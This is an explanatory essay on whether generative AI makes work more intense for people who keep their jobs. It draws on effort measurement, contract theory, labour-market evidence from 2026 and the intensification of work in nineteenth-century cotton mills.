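# Does generative AI make work more intense for people who keep their jobs?

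## What work intensification is, and how it relates to job loss

Work intensification is a rise in the effort a job takes per hour. People work faster, pause less or juggle more tasks at once, even if their working day stays the same length. Generative AI has revived interest in the subject, which is much older than computers. This software writes text, computer code and summaries on request, and the best-known example is ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Most of the public argument about these tools is about how many jobs they will destroy. A smaller argument is about whether a tool that shortens tasks gives people who keep their jobs an easier day or just more tasks.

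### Effort, hours, breadth and productivity

In *It's Been a Hard Day's Night*, the economist Francis Green (1999) divided work effort into extensive effort, which is the time a person spends at work, and intensive effort, which is how hard the person works during that time. The two can move in different directions. Average weekly hours in Britain, including overtime, fell from 37.7 in 1983 to 36.8 in 1998, but Green used several social surveys to show that effort per hour rose through both the 1980s and the 1990s. Studies of work intensification should therefore measure longer hours, paid or unpaid, separately from effort per hour.

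The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, says the intensity of work depends on how fast people perform tasks, how physically, mentally and emotionally demanding each task is, how much tasks overlap, and the gaps between them. Green uses the word "porosity" for those gaps, when body or mind rests. A new tool can change any of these, sometimes making work more intense in one respect and less in another. For example, if software answers the easy calls in a call centre and passes on the angry customers, the human agents may take fewer calls per hour but go home more tired. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) raises the possibility that people are left with the harder, more draining cases, but notes that the Indian evidence on this is thin.

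Breadth is the range of tasks that an employer expects of one worker. A marketing assistant who starts writing her own database queries with a chatbot has a broader job. Whether it is also more intense depends on whether she does less of something else. Green gives the example of a machine operator who learns to repair the machine. The operator gains a skill but can no longer rest while waiting for a mechanic.

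Plain productivity growth is the easiest thing to confuse with intensification. Green's framework keeps them apart with two equations. An organisation's output depends on the performance $q$ of each of its $n$ workers and on how efficiently it organises them, $\gamma$:

$$Q = f(q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n, \gamma)$$

Each worker's performance depends in turn on skill $s$ and effort $e$:

$$q_i = g(s_i, e_i)$$

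Workers can produce more because they know more, because their firm wastes less of their time, or because they work harder. Producing more in the same hours counts as intensification only if effort per hour rises. A programmer who finishes twice as much code with an AI assistant, while keeping the same pace and taking the same breaks, has become more productive without working more intensely.

Effort, especially mental effort, has no natural unit, so Green measures it against a norm. He proposes "permanent effort", the amount a person can keep giving without losing physical or mental health. A worker's effort is then a ratio to that norm, with 1 as normal. This makes surveys usable, since people can judge whether they work harder than normal even if they can't put a number on their effort. But it also assumes that the norm doesn't change. If a whole office gets used to a faster pace, its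 members may report normal effort when an outsider would see strain.

### The output identity

These pieces fit into one line of accounting:

**output = workers × hours per worker × effort per hour × output per unit of effort**

The first term is headcount. Hours per worker means all the time each person works, including evenings that payroll systems don't record. Effort per hour is Green's ratio of effort to the norm. The last term covers everything else, such as skill, organisation and equipment. An AI tool should raise this term if it does what its makers promise.

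The equation is true by definition, because the last term absorbs whatever the first three leave over, so it explains nothing about causes. It does help prevent a common mistake, which is to confuse better tools with more hurried work. Output per hour, the standard measure of labour productivity, is the product of the last two terms, so a rise in it could come from either.

### Five uses of a time saving

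A time saving is the fall in the time that a given task takes with an AI tool. An employer can do five things with one:

- employ fewer people
- produce more
- shorten hours
- raise quality
- leave slack, which economists call on-the-job leisure, meaning paid time at work that nobody spends working

In this example, ten people each work 40 hours a week, and their work fills all 400 hours. With a new tool, the same work takes 360 hours. If that work amounts to 400 units of output, an hour of normal effort used to yield 1 unit and now yields about 1.11.

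| What the employer does | Workers | Hours each | Effort per hour | Output per unit of effort | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (no tool) | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 400 |
| Employs fewer people | 9 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 400 |
| Shortens hours | 10 | 36 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 400 |
| Produces more | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 444 |
| Leaves slack | 10 | 40 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 400 |
| Cuts to eight people | 8 | 40 | 1.125 | 1.11 | 400 |
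| Keeps ten, asks for 20% more | 10 | 40 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 480 |

Suppose generative AI lets a team of ten, each working 40 hours a week, produce its usual 400 units in 360 hours instead of 400. The employer can use the 40 saved hours in several ways without making anyone work harder. Nine people can do the same work in their old hours, all ten can work 36 hours each, or all ten can keep their hours and produce 11% more (400 / 360 = 1.11). The team can also produce the same 400 units with more checking and redrafting, an improvement that may or may not appear in statistics, depending on how output is counted.

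With eight people, the 360 hours of work come to 45 hours each. If the week stays at 40 hours, each person has to work 12.5% harder to finish it. Output per hour then rises by 25%, and the tool accounts for less than half of that. They could instead work five more hours a week, which would be longer hours rather than intensification, or leave some of the work undone. Where job loss and intensification occur together like this, both result from the employer cutting more jobs than the tool's time savings could cover. In the last row of the table, work intensifies without job loss because the employer kept everyone and raised the target by more than the tool could deliver.

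An employer can end up in the eight-person case by accident. If the manager has already cut the team to nine people, but the net saving is only 20 hours because somebody has to check the tool's output, each of the nine has about 42 hours of work. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) simulates something similar for public sector teams on a 37-hour week. It removes posts and the work that a model classifies as automatable, then compares the remaining work with the remaining staff's hours. Staff have spare time at first, but the model fills most of it with checking automated output and handling cases that automation cannot resolve, until every remaining role is close to fully loaded. The simulation did not measure a real office, but it shows how supervising the tool can use up most of the time it appears to save.

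Slack may be more common than efficiency-minded economists expect. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the political writer Richard Hanania's reasons why a middle manager might keep staff whose reports a machine could write, including having someone to share the blame with and not wanting to feel like a villain. The IT workers interviewed for *AI in the Workplace* (2026) disagreed about whether AI would shorten their hours. Five expected it to, one thought it would only if the amount of work stayed the same, and another expected the same hours with new tasks.

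### What happened to jobs by late 2026

The common hypothesis that "AI intensifies work rather than destroying jobs" combines two claims, that employment holds up and that effort per hour rises among those employed. Either could be true without the other. Danish registers, which show no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, support the first claim. A Berkeley study inside one technology company supports the second.

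The United States has seen no general collapse in employment. The unemployment rate fell to 4.03% in November 2026 even as payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*. Lichtenberg describes a market with little hiring and little firing, in which employers made 5.4 million hires in September (a rate of 3.4%) and laid off 1.6 million people (about 1% of payrolls). The year began with fears of a wave of AI layoffs, but economists at Goldman Sachs now expect larger effects some time after 2027.

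If AI has reduced employment, the losses are at the entry level. The best-known evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present the August revision of their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They sort occupations by AI exposure, which is an estimate of how much AI could affect an occupation's tasks, not a measure of actual use. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the adjustment came from reduced hiring, and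 the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and do not attribute them to AI. Some evidence supports AI as an explanation. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks once they account for education, and some of the divergence predates generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, although both point in the same direction. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), with data through mid-2026, also finds fewer young workers in exposed occupations and no significant change in total employment.

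The evidence that most complicates an AI explanation for young workers' job losses comes from earlier recessions. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) took the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries relative to other industries, and subtracted the same comparison for older workers. In government data the result is −0.178 on a logarithmic scale, a relative fall of about 16%. The same calculation gives −0.168 for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and −0.193 for 2008–2009 and its aftermath, so young people in these industries fell behind about as far before generative AI chatbots existed. In those earlier episodes, however, employment in exposed industries also shrank for older workers, while the current estimate for them is slightly positive, though imprecise. The estimate from a second government survey is sensitive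 to method, shrinking from −0.127 to −0.020 when Meng and Chen weight the data differently.

The shortfall in white-collar jobs as a whole also has several possible causes. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. The researchers attribute the gap more to slow hiring than to layoffs, and say that high interest rates and a correction after over-hiring during the pandemic may explain part of it.

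The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 692,510 announced job cuts from January to November 2026, down 41% from the year before (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 142,393 of them, or 21%, to AI, and in November alone the share was 28%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The number of cuts attributed to AI is growing quickly, but it is small compared with ordinary turnover. The eleven-month total of these announced cuts is less than a tenth of the layoffs that US employers made in September.

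Companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs are also unreliable. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors prefer a story about efficiency to one about over-hiring. Productivity figures do not settle AI's role either. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, reports one analyst's finding that productivity growth in the three industries that use AI most rose from 2.2% to 5.0% after 2022, with the caution that lower headcount may explain the gain. Fewer people may be producing the same output, and the figure does not show how much of the gain comes from AI and how much from those workers.

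A hiring freeze can also intensify work. When a junior employee leaves and the firm does not replace her, layoff counts do not rise, but her colleagues may take over her work. None of these employment series measure whether they do.

### The workload of those who remain

Direct evidence on workloads after AI layoffs is scarce, and most of it comes from companies with something to sell. The clearest statement by an employer comes from Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, which cut 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, in February 2026 and explicitly credited AI. *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, acknowledged that the remaining employees would take on more work in the near term. Ahuja expects better tools to help. She also points to a 40% rise since September in the code each engineer puts into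 production, and to gross profit per employee heading for about $2 million, double the 2025 level. Both ratios would rise whether the tools were excellent or the engineers were exhausted. Critics say Block had over-hired, in which case some of the lost jobs may have left little work to pass on.

Polls of people who kept their jobs after layoffs mostly find heavier workloads. In a survey of 900 US professionals by the outplacement company Careerminds, 32.6% reported much more work afterwards and 42.4% slightly more, according to HCL Review's *4 in 5 of Layoff Survivors Took On Additional Work* (2026). In a poll reported by the trade magazine Employee Experience, 61% of survivors felt the increase at once and 60% still had it a month later, so it outlasted the initial confusion. In the same poll, 42% said they frequently or constantly got tasks outside their expertise without adequate training,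 so some survivors had more varied work as well as more of it. Both polls cover all kinds of layoffs, not just those linked to AI. "More work" could also mean longer hours rather than a faster pace.

Two other polls asked about AI. Resume Builder, a job-application site, asked workers whether they had used AI to take over co-workers' tasks. At companies with many layoffs in the past year, 74.3% had, compared with 35.2% where layoffs seemed unlikely. These workers may have feared losing their own jobs, or laid-off co-workers may have left tasks that somebody had to do. Careerminds polled employers that had made AI-led cuts, and 54.6% regretted them because the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected. This resembles the eight-person case, except that these employers hadn't planned for the checking.

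The most careful measurement predates generative AI. *Making Do With Less*, by Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, uses records of individual output from a large US services company between June 2006 and May 2010, a period that includes a deep recession. Output per worker can rise in a slump because the firm sheds its weaker staff or because those who remain work harder, and individual records make it possible to distinguish the two. According to Ivanchev's summary, *Does the productivity of individual workers increase during recessions?* (2014), productivity rose by about 5% across more than 23,000 workers, mostly because people worked harder, and the finding held among those who stayed for the whole period. Workers finished their daily tasks faster, and those who had been below the median before the recession sped up the most. Effort was higher in places with more unemployment.

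So workers do work harder when they have reason to fear for their jobs, even without a new tool. It is hard to judge how far this applies in 2026. Unemployment is far lower than in 2009, which should weaken the threat. But the hiring rate is only 3.4%, so workers thinking about quitting an overloaded job have few chances to find another.

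## Economic theory: who gets the time that a tool saves

When a tool saves a worker time, she may use that time to do more work, either because she fears for her job or because extra output earns her a bonus. She may also keep quiet about the saving and take a longer lunch. Economists have separate theories for each of these cases. The best developed is about pay that depends on results, and *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI.

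### Pay for results

Employers can rarely see effort, only results, which also depend on luck. Paying for results encourages effort, but it exposes workers to bad luck, and they want compensation for that. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the best compromise in 1987. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) derives a simple version. The version here adds one term for how productive the worker's effort is.

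The worker chooses an effort level $e$, and output is

$$x = a e + \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is the output that a unit of effort yields and $\varepsilon$ is luck, a random term with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The employer pays a salary $\alpha$ plus a share $\beta$ of output, so pay is $\alpha + \beta x$. Effort costs the worker $c e^2/2$, which makes each extra unit more tiring than the one before. The worker dislikes risk to a degree $r$, and the employer does not mind it. Under the usual technical assumptions (exponential utility and normally distributed luck), the job is worth this much to the worker:

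$$\alpha + \beta a e - \frac{c e^2}{2} - \frac{r \beta^2 \sigma^2}{2}$$

The variance of pay is $\beta^2\sigma^2$. The last term is $r$ times half that variance, which is the amount the worker would give up to have a guaranteed income instead.

One more unit of effort brings the worker $\beta a$ in pay and costs her $ce$ in fatigue. She stops where the two are equal:

$$e = \frac{\beta a}{c}$$

The employer knows this when choosing $\beta$. Since the salary only moves money between the two sides, the best share is the one that maximises their joint gain, which is expected output minus the costs of effort and risk. With the worker's choice of $e$ put in, the joint gain is

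$$\frac{\beta a^2}{c} - \frac{\beta^2 a^2}{2c} - \frac{r\beta^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

and it peaks where its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is zero:

$$\beta = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + r c \sigma^2}$$

The share is always between 0 and 1. It is smaller when workers fear risk more, when the work is more tiring, and when luck matters more. Georgiadis works through the same algebra with $a$ fixed at 1 in the lecture notes *Moral Hazard*, and points out that in a one-off setting, severely punishing very poor results would work better than a constant share. Holmström answers that people game such schemes. For example, a salesperson who can't reach this month's target will push sales into the next month. A constant share removes that incentive because every sale is worth the same to her.

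The table gives the values of the formulas when $c$ and $r$ both equal 1. The pay column is for a worker whose best alternative to this job is worth zero.

| Case | $a$ | $\sigma^2$ | Share $\beta$ | Effort $e$ | Output $ae$ | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AI makes effort more productive | 1.2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| AI monitoring halves the noise | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
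| AI replaces part of the worker's contribution | 0.8 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

A better tool raises effort for two reasons. Each unit of effort now produces more, so even at the old share of 0.50 the worker would raise her effort to 0.60. Stronger incentives also become more profitable for the employer, who raises the share to 0.59, and that takes effort to 0.71. Jiang and colleagues' formula for $\beta$ omits this second reason because it is correct only when productivity equals 1. The sizes in the table are arbitrary, but in this example output rises by 70%, while the tool would have raised it by only 20% had effort stayed the same. The rest of the gain comes from the worker's extra effort.

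Monitoring makes measured output reflect effort more and luck less, without making anyone's effort more productive. Paying for results therefore carries less risk, and the employer can do more of it. More generally, under Holmström's "informativeness principle", an extra signal is valuable to the employer if, and only if, it adds information about what the worker did. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI signals about workers' effort and ability. Such signals reduce "information rents", the extra pay that workers can command because they know things their employer doesn't.

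Pay goes up in both cases, but the worker is no better off because the increase exactly offsets her extra fatigue and risk. The employer keeps the rest of the gain.

### When a tool lowers effort

Effort falls instead of rising if AI takes over what the worker used to contribute. In the last row of the table, a unit of her effort adds 0.8 instead of 1, and her effort falls to 0.31. AI affects her effort only by changing $a$, the amount each unit of effort adds. If a machine produced an extra 10 units alongside her, $a$ would stay the same and so would her effort.

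When AI makes fewer errors, it can become more expensive to motivate workers to check its output. In the model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the AI makes an error with probability $p$, and a human who makes effort $e$ catches it with probability $q(e)$. If the employer pays a bonus $b$ for each correct result, extra checking earns the worker $b\,p\,q'(e)$, where $q'(e)$ is the gain in detection from a little more effort. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the bonus has to be ten times as large to keep the worker equally alert, and the employer pays it almost every time because the AI is almost always right. The paper credits the general result to Bastani and Cachon (2025), who call it the human–AI contracting paradox. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which models the same tension and tests it on 181 professional recruiters, concludes that a better algorithm can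 produce worse combined results because people become inattentive. *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) has a more extreme result for teams, where access to AI can lead members to make no effort at all even when the tool barely helps.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that low effort could become the normal way to organise work. They assume that AI makes "good enough" work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. In their model, a careful worker has an effort cost of $c_H$ and always succeeds, while a careless worker has a lower effort cost of $c_L$ and succeeds with probability $q$. The employer cannot fine workers for failure, so to get careful work it has to pay at least $(c_H - c_L)/(1-q)$ for success.

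Suppose success in a job is worth 40, $q$ is 0.7, careful work costs the worker 10 and careless work costs her 4. She could get 5 elsewhere. Careful work requires pay of 6/0.3 = 20, which leaves the employer 20. Careless work would leave it 19, so the employer pays for careful work. Now AI cuts the two effort costs to 9 and 1. Both kinds of work are easier, but careful work now requires pay of 8/0.3, or about 27, which leaves the employer 13. Careless work leaves it 22. The employer switches to careless work, the worker's net benefit falls from 10 to 5, and their combined benefit falls from 30 to 27. Fahn and colleagues show that, with other numbers, even the employer can end up worse off.

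Their argument depends on their assumption about AI, which they base on experiments in which weaker performers gained most from the tools. A tool that also made excellent work much easier would not widen the gap between the two costs.

AI can also make effort harder to see. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer held with professionals. Where the interviews touched on how much labour a piece of work reflected, people let AI obscure this in 82.4% of cases and resisted in 5.5%. One software developer had AI "do all the work" while appearing to lead the project. In the contract model this resembles a rise in noise, and doubling $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 2 lowers effort from 0.50 to 0.33. Employers' monitoring software may therefore raise effort while workers' own chatbots lower it.

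### Salaries and unmeasured work

Most employees, as Holmström acknowledges, are on fixed pay. For them, $\beta$ can be stretched to cover promotions and performance reviews. But *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why employers might want $\beta$ to be low. Jobs consist of several tasks, and some are hard to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend less time teaching curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured task is essential and competes with the measured one for the worker's time, the best contract can be a flat salary, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly.

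This weakens the prediction about monitoring. Software that counts closed support tickets makes it easier to reward closing them, but it doesn't measure whether customers got good advice. A sensible employer might therefore leave pay unchanged. If the employer rewarded closed tickets anyway, workers would close more of them and give worse advice. They would be shifting effort from one task to the other, and their total effort might not rise.

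The variable $e$ is also ambiguous, since it can stand for effort per hour or for hours worked. Jiang and colleagues read it as the length of the workday, and in their time-diary data, AI exposure is associated with longer hours. The same algebra would fit a worker whose workday stays the same length but who skips her breaks.

### Income, leisure and bargaining power

In the basic model, a richer worker works exactly as hard as a poorer one, and bargaining power changes only a worker's salary $\alpha$. In practice, people often work less when they have more money, which economists call the income effect. A higher hourly wage also has a substitution effect, which encourages people to work more because they give up more pay for each hour off.

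A freelance translator who handles 500 words an hour at 8 cents a word earns $40 an hour, or $1,600 in a 40-hour week. A tool then lets her handle 625 words an hour with the same effort.

| What happens to the rate per word | Rate | Earnings per hour | Hours needed for $1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 8 cents | $50.00 | 32 |
| It falls in line with the time saving | 6.4 cents | $40.00 | 40 |
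| It falls further | 5 cents | $31.25 | 51 |

The tool is the same in all three rows, and only the translator's rate differs. If her rate stays the same, she keeps the whole gain and can take Fridays off, although she may prefer to keep working at the higher hourly wage. If the rate falls in proportion to the time saved, her clients or the agency get the gain, and she translates 25% more words for the same money. At 5 cents a word, she has to work eleven more hours to earn what she did before.

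Jiang and colleagues extend the contract model to allow for this. They find that better alternatives have no single effect on working time, but reduce it if the worker enjoys spending more when she has time off, or if her alternatives are already very good. Bargaining power therefore affects hours as well as pay. A worker with only one plausible employer in town has little bargaining power. Her employer may have little to share anyway if it faces strong competition, because the gain then goes to customers, who get lower prices and better quality and come to expect more.

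Workers may not press hard for a share of the time a tool saves. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* describes a group of optimistic workers, only 6% of the sample, in which 14% said they were more likely to ask for a raise since AI arrived in their industry. Employers can also consider bargaining when they choose technology. *Study*, an MIT News article (Dizikes, 2026), reports research which found that US firms since 1980 have often aimed automation at workers who earned a wage premium, and lost some productivity as a result.

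### The ratchet effect and hidden savings

All of this assumes that the employer sets fixed terms. In practice, employers learn from what workers produce. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise whose future targets depend on its current performance. The enterprise has to weigh the reward for a better result now against the harder target that follows.

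Suppose an analyst meets her target of 20 reports a month and would earn $10 for each extra report. A chatbot now lets her write 24 in the same time, which would earn her an extra $40 that month. But if her manager then raises the target to 24, she has to write four more reports every month for no extra pay. She does better by handing in 20 and keeping the time she saves, about 27 hours in a 160-hour month, so her employer sees no change in output from the tool it paid for.

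Part of the time that AI saves seems to become on-the-job leisure. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey-based study, finds that leisure's share of users' time at work rises by 1.3 percentage points. Users may be hiding the extra leisure from their managers, or their managers may know and not mind.

The ratchet effect also depends on competition in the labour market. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without such competition. When they introduced competition, the effects almost disappeared, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. Under competition, workers can leave an employer that punishes good performance, and employers can replace workers who hold back.

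Workers have other reasons to conceal AI use, which makes the ratchet hard to identify. They may be embarrassed to rely on AI. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who knew that a human-resources specialist would see how much they relied on AI recommendations used them 14% less than workers whose use was private. They also did worse at the task, even though the specialist could see their performance too. Workers may also worry about training their replacement. In the model in *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025), they give up better quality and easier work to protect their bargaining power over wages. Van Nuenen and colleagues found plenty of concealment in their interviews, but they didn't test whether people were afraid of higher targets.

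### Fear and control

Fear of dismissal has its own model. Shapiro and Stiglitz, in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), start from an employer who cannot observe effort without cost. In a stripped-down version of their argument, a worker who slacks saves herself effort worth $k$ a month and runs a risk $p$ that the employer catches and dismisses her. If losing the job would cost her $L$, she works as long as

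$$p L \ge k$$

Suppose avoiding the effort is worth $100 a month to a worker, and she has a 5% chance each month of being caught and dismissed. She will keep up the effort only if having the job is worth at least $2,000 more to her than losing it. Employers can create that gap by paying more than the going rate, which economists call an efficiency wage. Higher unemployment widens the gap, because a dismissed worker then takes longer to find another job. Lazear and colleagues found more effort where unemployment was higher, which fits this model.

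If AI monitoring doubles the chance of detection to 10%, a gap of $1,000 is enough. The employer can then demand more effort or pay less for the same effort. In the contract model, better monitoring raises pay because the employer has to compensate the worker for working harder. Here the employer doesn't have to, because the worker would rather keep the job on worse terms than lose it. AI might raise effort in this way even if nobody uses it, because people think it could replace them.

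In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American Marxist Harry Braverman argued that an employer buys a worker's time but still has to turn it into work. Skilled workers can resist because they know how to do the job and the manager doesn't. Managers therefore separate planning from doing, break the job into simple steps, and hire lower-paid workers to perform them at a pace that management sets. Sociologists call this approach labour process theory. It holds that managers choose technology partly for the control it gives them.

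Fahn and colleagues describe their low-paid jobs as a modern form of Braverman's deskilling, but in their model employers stop paying for hard work and get less of it, whereas Braverman argued that deskilling allows management to speed work up. Which account applies depends largely on whether software can set the pace. Call centre software can do this by routing the next caller as soon as the last one hangs up, but it is much harder to set the pace for someone who writes legal opinions.

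Green's idea of effort-biased technical change requires no such intention to control. Technical change is effort-biased if it raises the return to working hard. Green thought this helped to explain the rise in effort in Britain. Computers and phones allowed managers to fill gaps in the working day with the next task, and workers willing to keep going could produce much more. In the contract model, the higher return to working hard is a rise in $a$.

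### More work to do, and work people like

Work can also intensify because customers buy more when prices fall. Suppose AI allows a firm to do 25% more per hour, and it cuts its prices to match. If a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1.5%, total hours of work rise by 12%. If sales rise by only about 0.5%, hours fall by 11%. In the first case, existing staff have to do the extra work if the firm isn't hiring. Something similar happens inside organisations, where people often request fewer analyses because each one takes so long. A manager who used to request one forecast a quarter may request one a week once it takes an hour.

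Workers can also use the saved time to do the rest of their job better. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* calls this the focus mechanism: a lawyer who no longer has to review documents can take more care over strategy. Jobs may also become broader. Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that AI that reduces the context lost between tasks can lead firms to regroup those tasks into different jobs, even if it automates none of them.

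These theories mostly treat work as a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom already assumed that people may enjoy working up to some limit, and Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, builds a model on that assumption. His workers do several tasks that all have to go well for the product to be worth anything. The employer can pay an hourly wage for the whole bundle, or pay for a minimum time on each task and leave workers free to add more. Under the second contract, workers add unpaid time to the tasks they like. This doesn't save the employer money, because the wage bill is the same under both contracts for any division of time that both can support. But the employer can't hold enjoyable tasks below the time that workers choose to give them, because the contract sets only a minimum. Gans calls the resulting reason to automate "containment", meaning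 that an employer might give a task to AI because workers like it enough to spend more time on it than the employer wants.

Two jobs with the same payroll records can involve different hours and a different mix of tasks. Epstein and Kimball (2021) argue in *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work* that as work becomes more pleasant, hours can stay roughly constant even if higher wages alone would lead people to work less. If AI removes the dull tasks, some people may work longer because they want to.

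### Predictions that separate the accounts

Most of these theories can explain why someone works harder after getting an AI tool, so it is hard to identify the cause from that finding alone. The theories differ on who works harder and under what conditions.

| Account | Who should work harder or longer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More productive effort | People whose own contribution AI strengthens, including the self-employed | An equal rise where AI replaces the worker's contribution |
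| Better monitoring | Employees whose effort AI makes easier to measure | An equal rise among the self-employed |
| Cheaper "good enough" work | Nobody; effort and pay both fall | Careful work and its pay hold up |
| Income effect | People with little bargaining power | Equally long hours among people with many good offers |
| Ratchet effect | People whose employer has discovered the time saving | Workers report savings freely although targets follow output |
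| Efficiency wages | People who would struggle to find another job | Effort unrelated to the chance of finding other work |
| Labour process | People whose jobs managers have split up and paced | Most of the rise is among people who set their own pace |
| Effort-biased change | People whose gaps between tasks the tool fills | Pauses as long as before |
| Growing demand | Staff of firms whose orders grow faster than hiring | Higher effort without higher output |
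| Enjoyable tasks | People who like the tasks that remain | Extra unpaid time goes to tasks people dislike |

Pay helps to distinguish the two accounts of monitoring. Pay should rise with effort if employers share out more of the results, but it can stay flat or fall as effort rises if they rely on the threat of dismissal. Jiang and colleagues point out that the self-employed are also a useful comparison, because a better tool affects them as much as anyone but no boss monitors them.

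Two of the theories imply conflicting responses to the weak hiring of 2026. People who can't easily find another job have more to lose from dismissal, so one theory predicts that they will work harder. They also have less protection against a manager who raises their targets, so the other predicts that they will be more careful to hide the time AI saves them. The same person could do both, for example by answering messages at nine in the evening to look committed but not mentioning that the weekly report now takes ten minutes.

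## Historical cases: mills, assembly lines, computers and warehouse robots

In the 1840s, British mill owners, factory inspectors and members of Parliament argued over whether people could do twelve hours' work in eleven. Employers have since had similar arguments with weavers, car workers, nurses and warehouse staff. Enough time has passed to check the theories against what happened in these older cases, but people at the time usually counted machines, cloth or injuries and hardly ever measured effort itself.

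### Marx and the English cotton mills

Marx wrote the best-known account in *Capital Volume One* (1867), drawing heavily on the reports of government factory inspectors. He cited a cotton magnate named Ashworth, who had told the economist Nassau Senior that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while a mill hand who walks out does the same to £100,000. Marx argued that machinery first made the working day longer, because owners with that much money tied up wanted to run the machines as long as possible and earn the money back before somebody invented a better one. When Parliament limited the day, owners tried to get more out of each hour by running the machines faster and giving each worker more of them to mind. Marx described this as filling the "pores" of the working day more closely, the same image as Green's porosity.

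Marx's cleanest evidence comes from Robert Gardner's two large factories in Preston, where the day was cut from twelve hours to eleven in April 1844. Mill owners were then telling Parliament that their workers could hardly be more attentive. Gardner's weaving department got no new machinery, and nothing changed except the hours. The weavers' average weekly pay was 10 shillings and 1½ pence before the cut and 10 shillings and 3½ pence in the ten weeks after it. If the rate per piece stayed the same, they were weaving 1.6% more cloth a week in 8% less time, or about 11% more per hour. Marx attributed this to steadier work and less wasted time, but better daylight may also have helped, since the comparison runs from winter into summer.

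Marx relied on speeches in Parliament and official returns for information about the machines themselves. A "mule" in the table is a spinning machine with a carriage that rolls out and back as the spinner walks with it. A "pick" is one pass of the shuttle across a loom.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a spinner walked in 12 hours, following two mules | 8 (1815) | 20 (1832) |
| Picks per minute on a power loom | 60 (1819) | 140 (1842) |
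| Turns per minute of a mule spindle | 5,000 (1839) | 6,000 (1862) |
| Spindles per worker in silk mills | 19.5 (1856) | 26.5 (1862) |

The walking distance comes closest to a direct measure of effort, but the figure is from Lord Ashley, who was campaigning for a shorter working day and had every reason to pick striking examples. Machine speed is a weaker measure, because a faster machine may simply be a better one. The engineer James Nasmyth told the inspectors in 1852 that steam engines were doing at least 50% more work for the same weight of machinery, a gain that required no extra effort from workers.

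The dates fit poorly with Marx's argument. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 covered women and young people, and in practice shortened the day for many men too. But loom speeds had already more than doubled in the 23 years to 1842, while mule spindles sped up by only a fifth in the 23 years to 1862. The comparison is rough because looms and mules are different machines, and Marx himself wrote that hours and intensity had risen together for half a century. Still, it suggests that owners would have kept speeding up their machines with or without the law. The evidence on staffing fits his argument better. In 1863 Ferrand, a member of Parliament, reported that one person with two helpers used to mind two looms, but that one person now minded three, and often four, without helpers.

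Mill owners set the pace of work, within limits. The factory inspector Leonard Horner described how they ran their machines as fast as they could without wearing them out, spoiling the cloth or exhausting the workers. Owners often went too fast, lost more to breakages than they gained in speed, and had to slow down again. In 1845 Horner concluded that sensible owners must already be at the maximum, so eleven hours could never yield as much as twelve. Ten years later he admitted that he had underestimated how much both machines and people could speed up.

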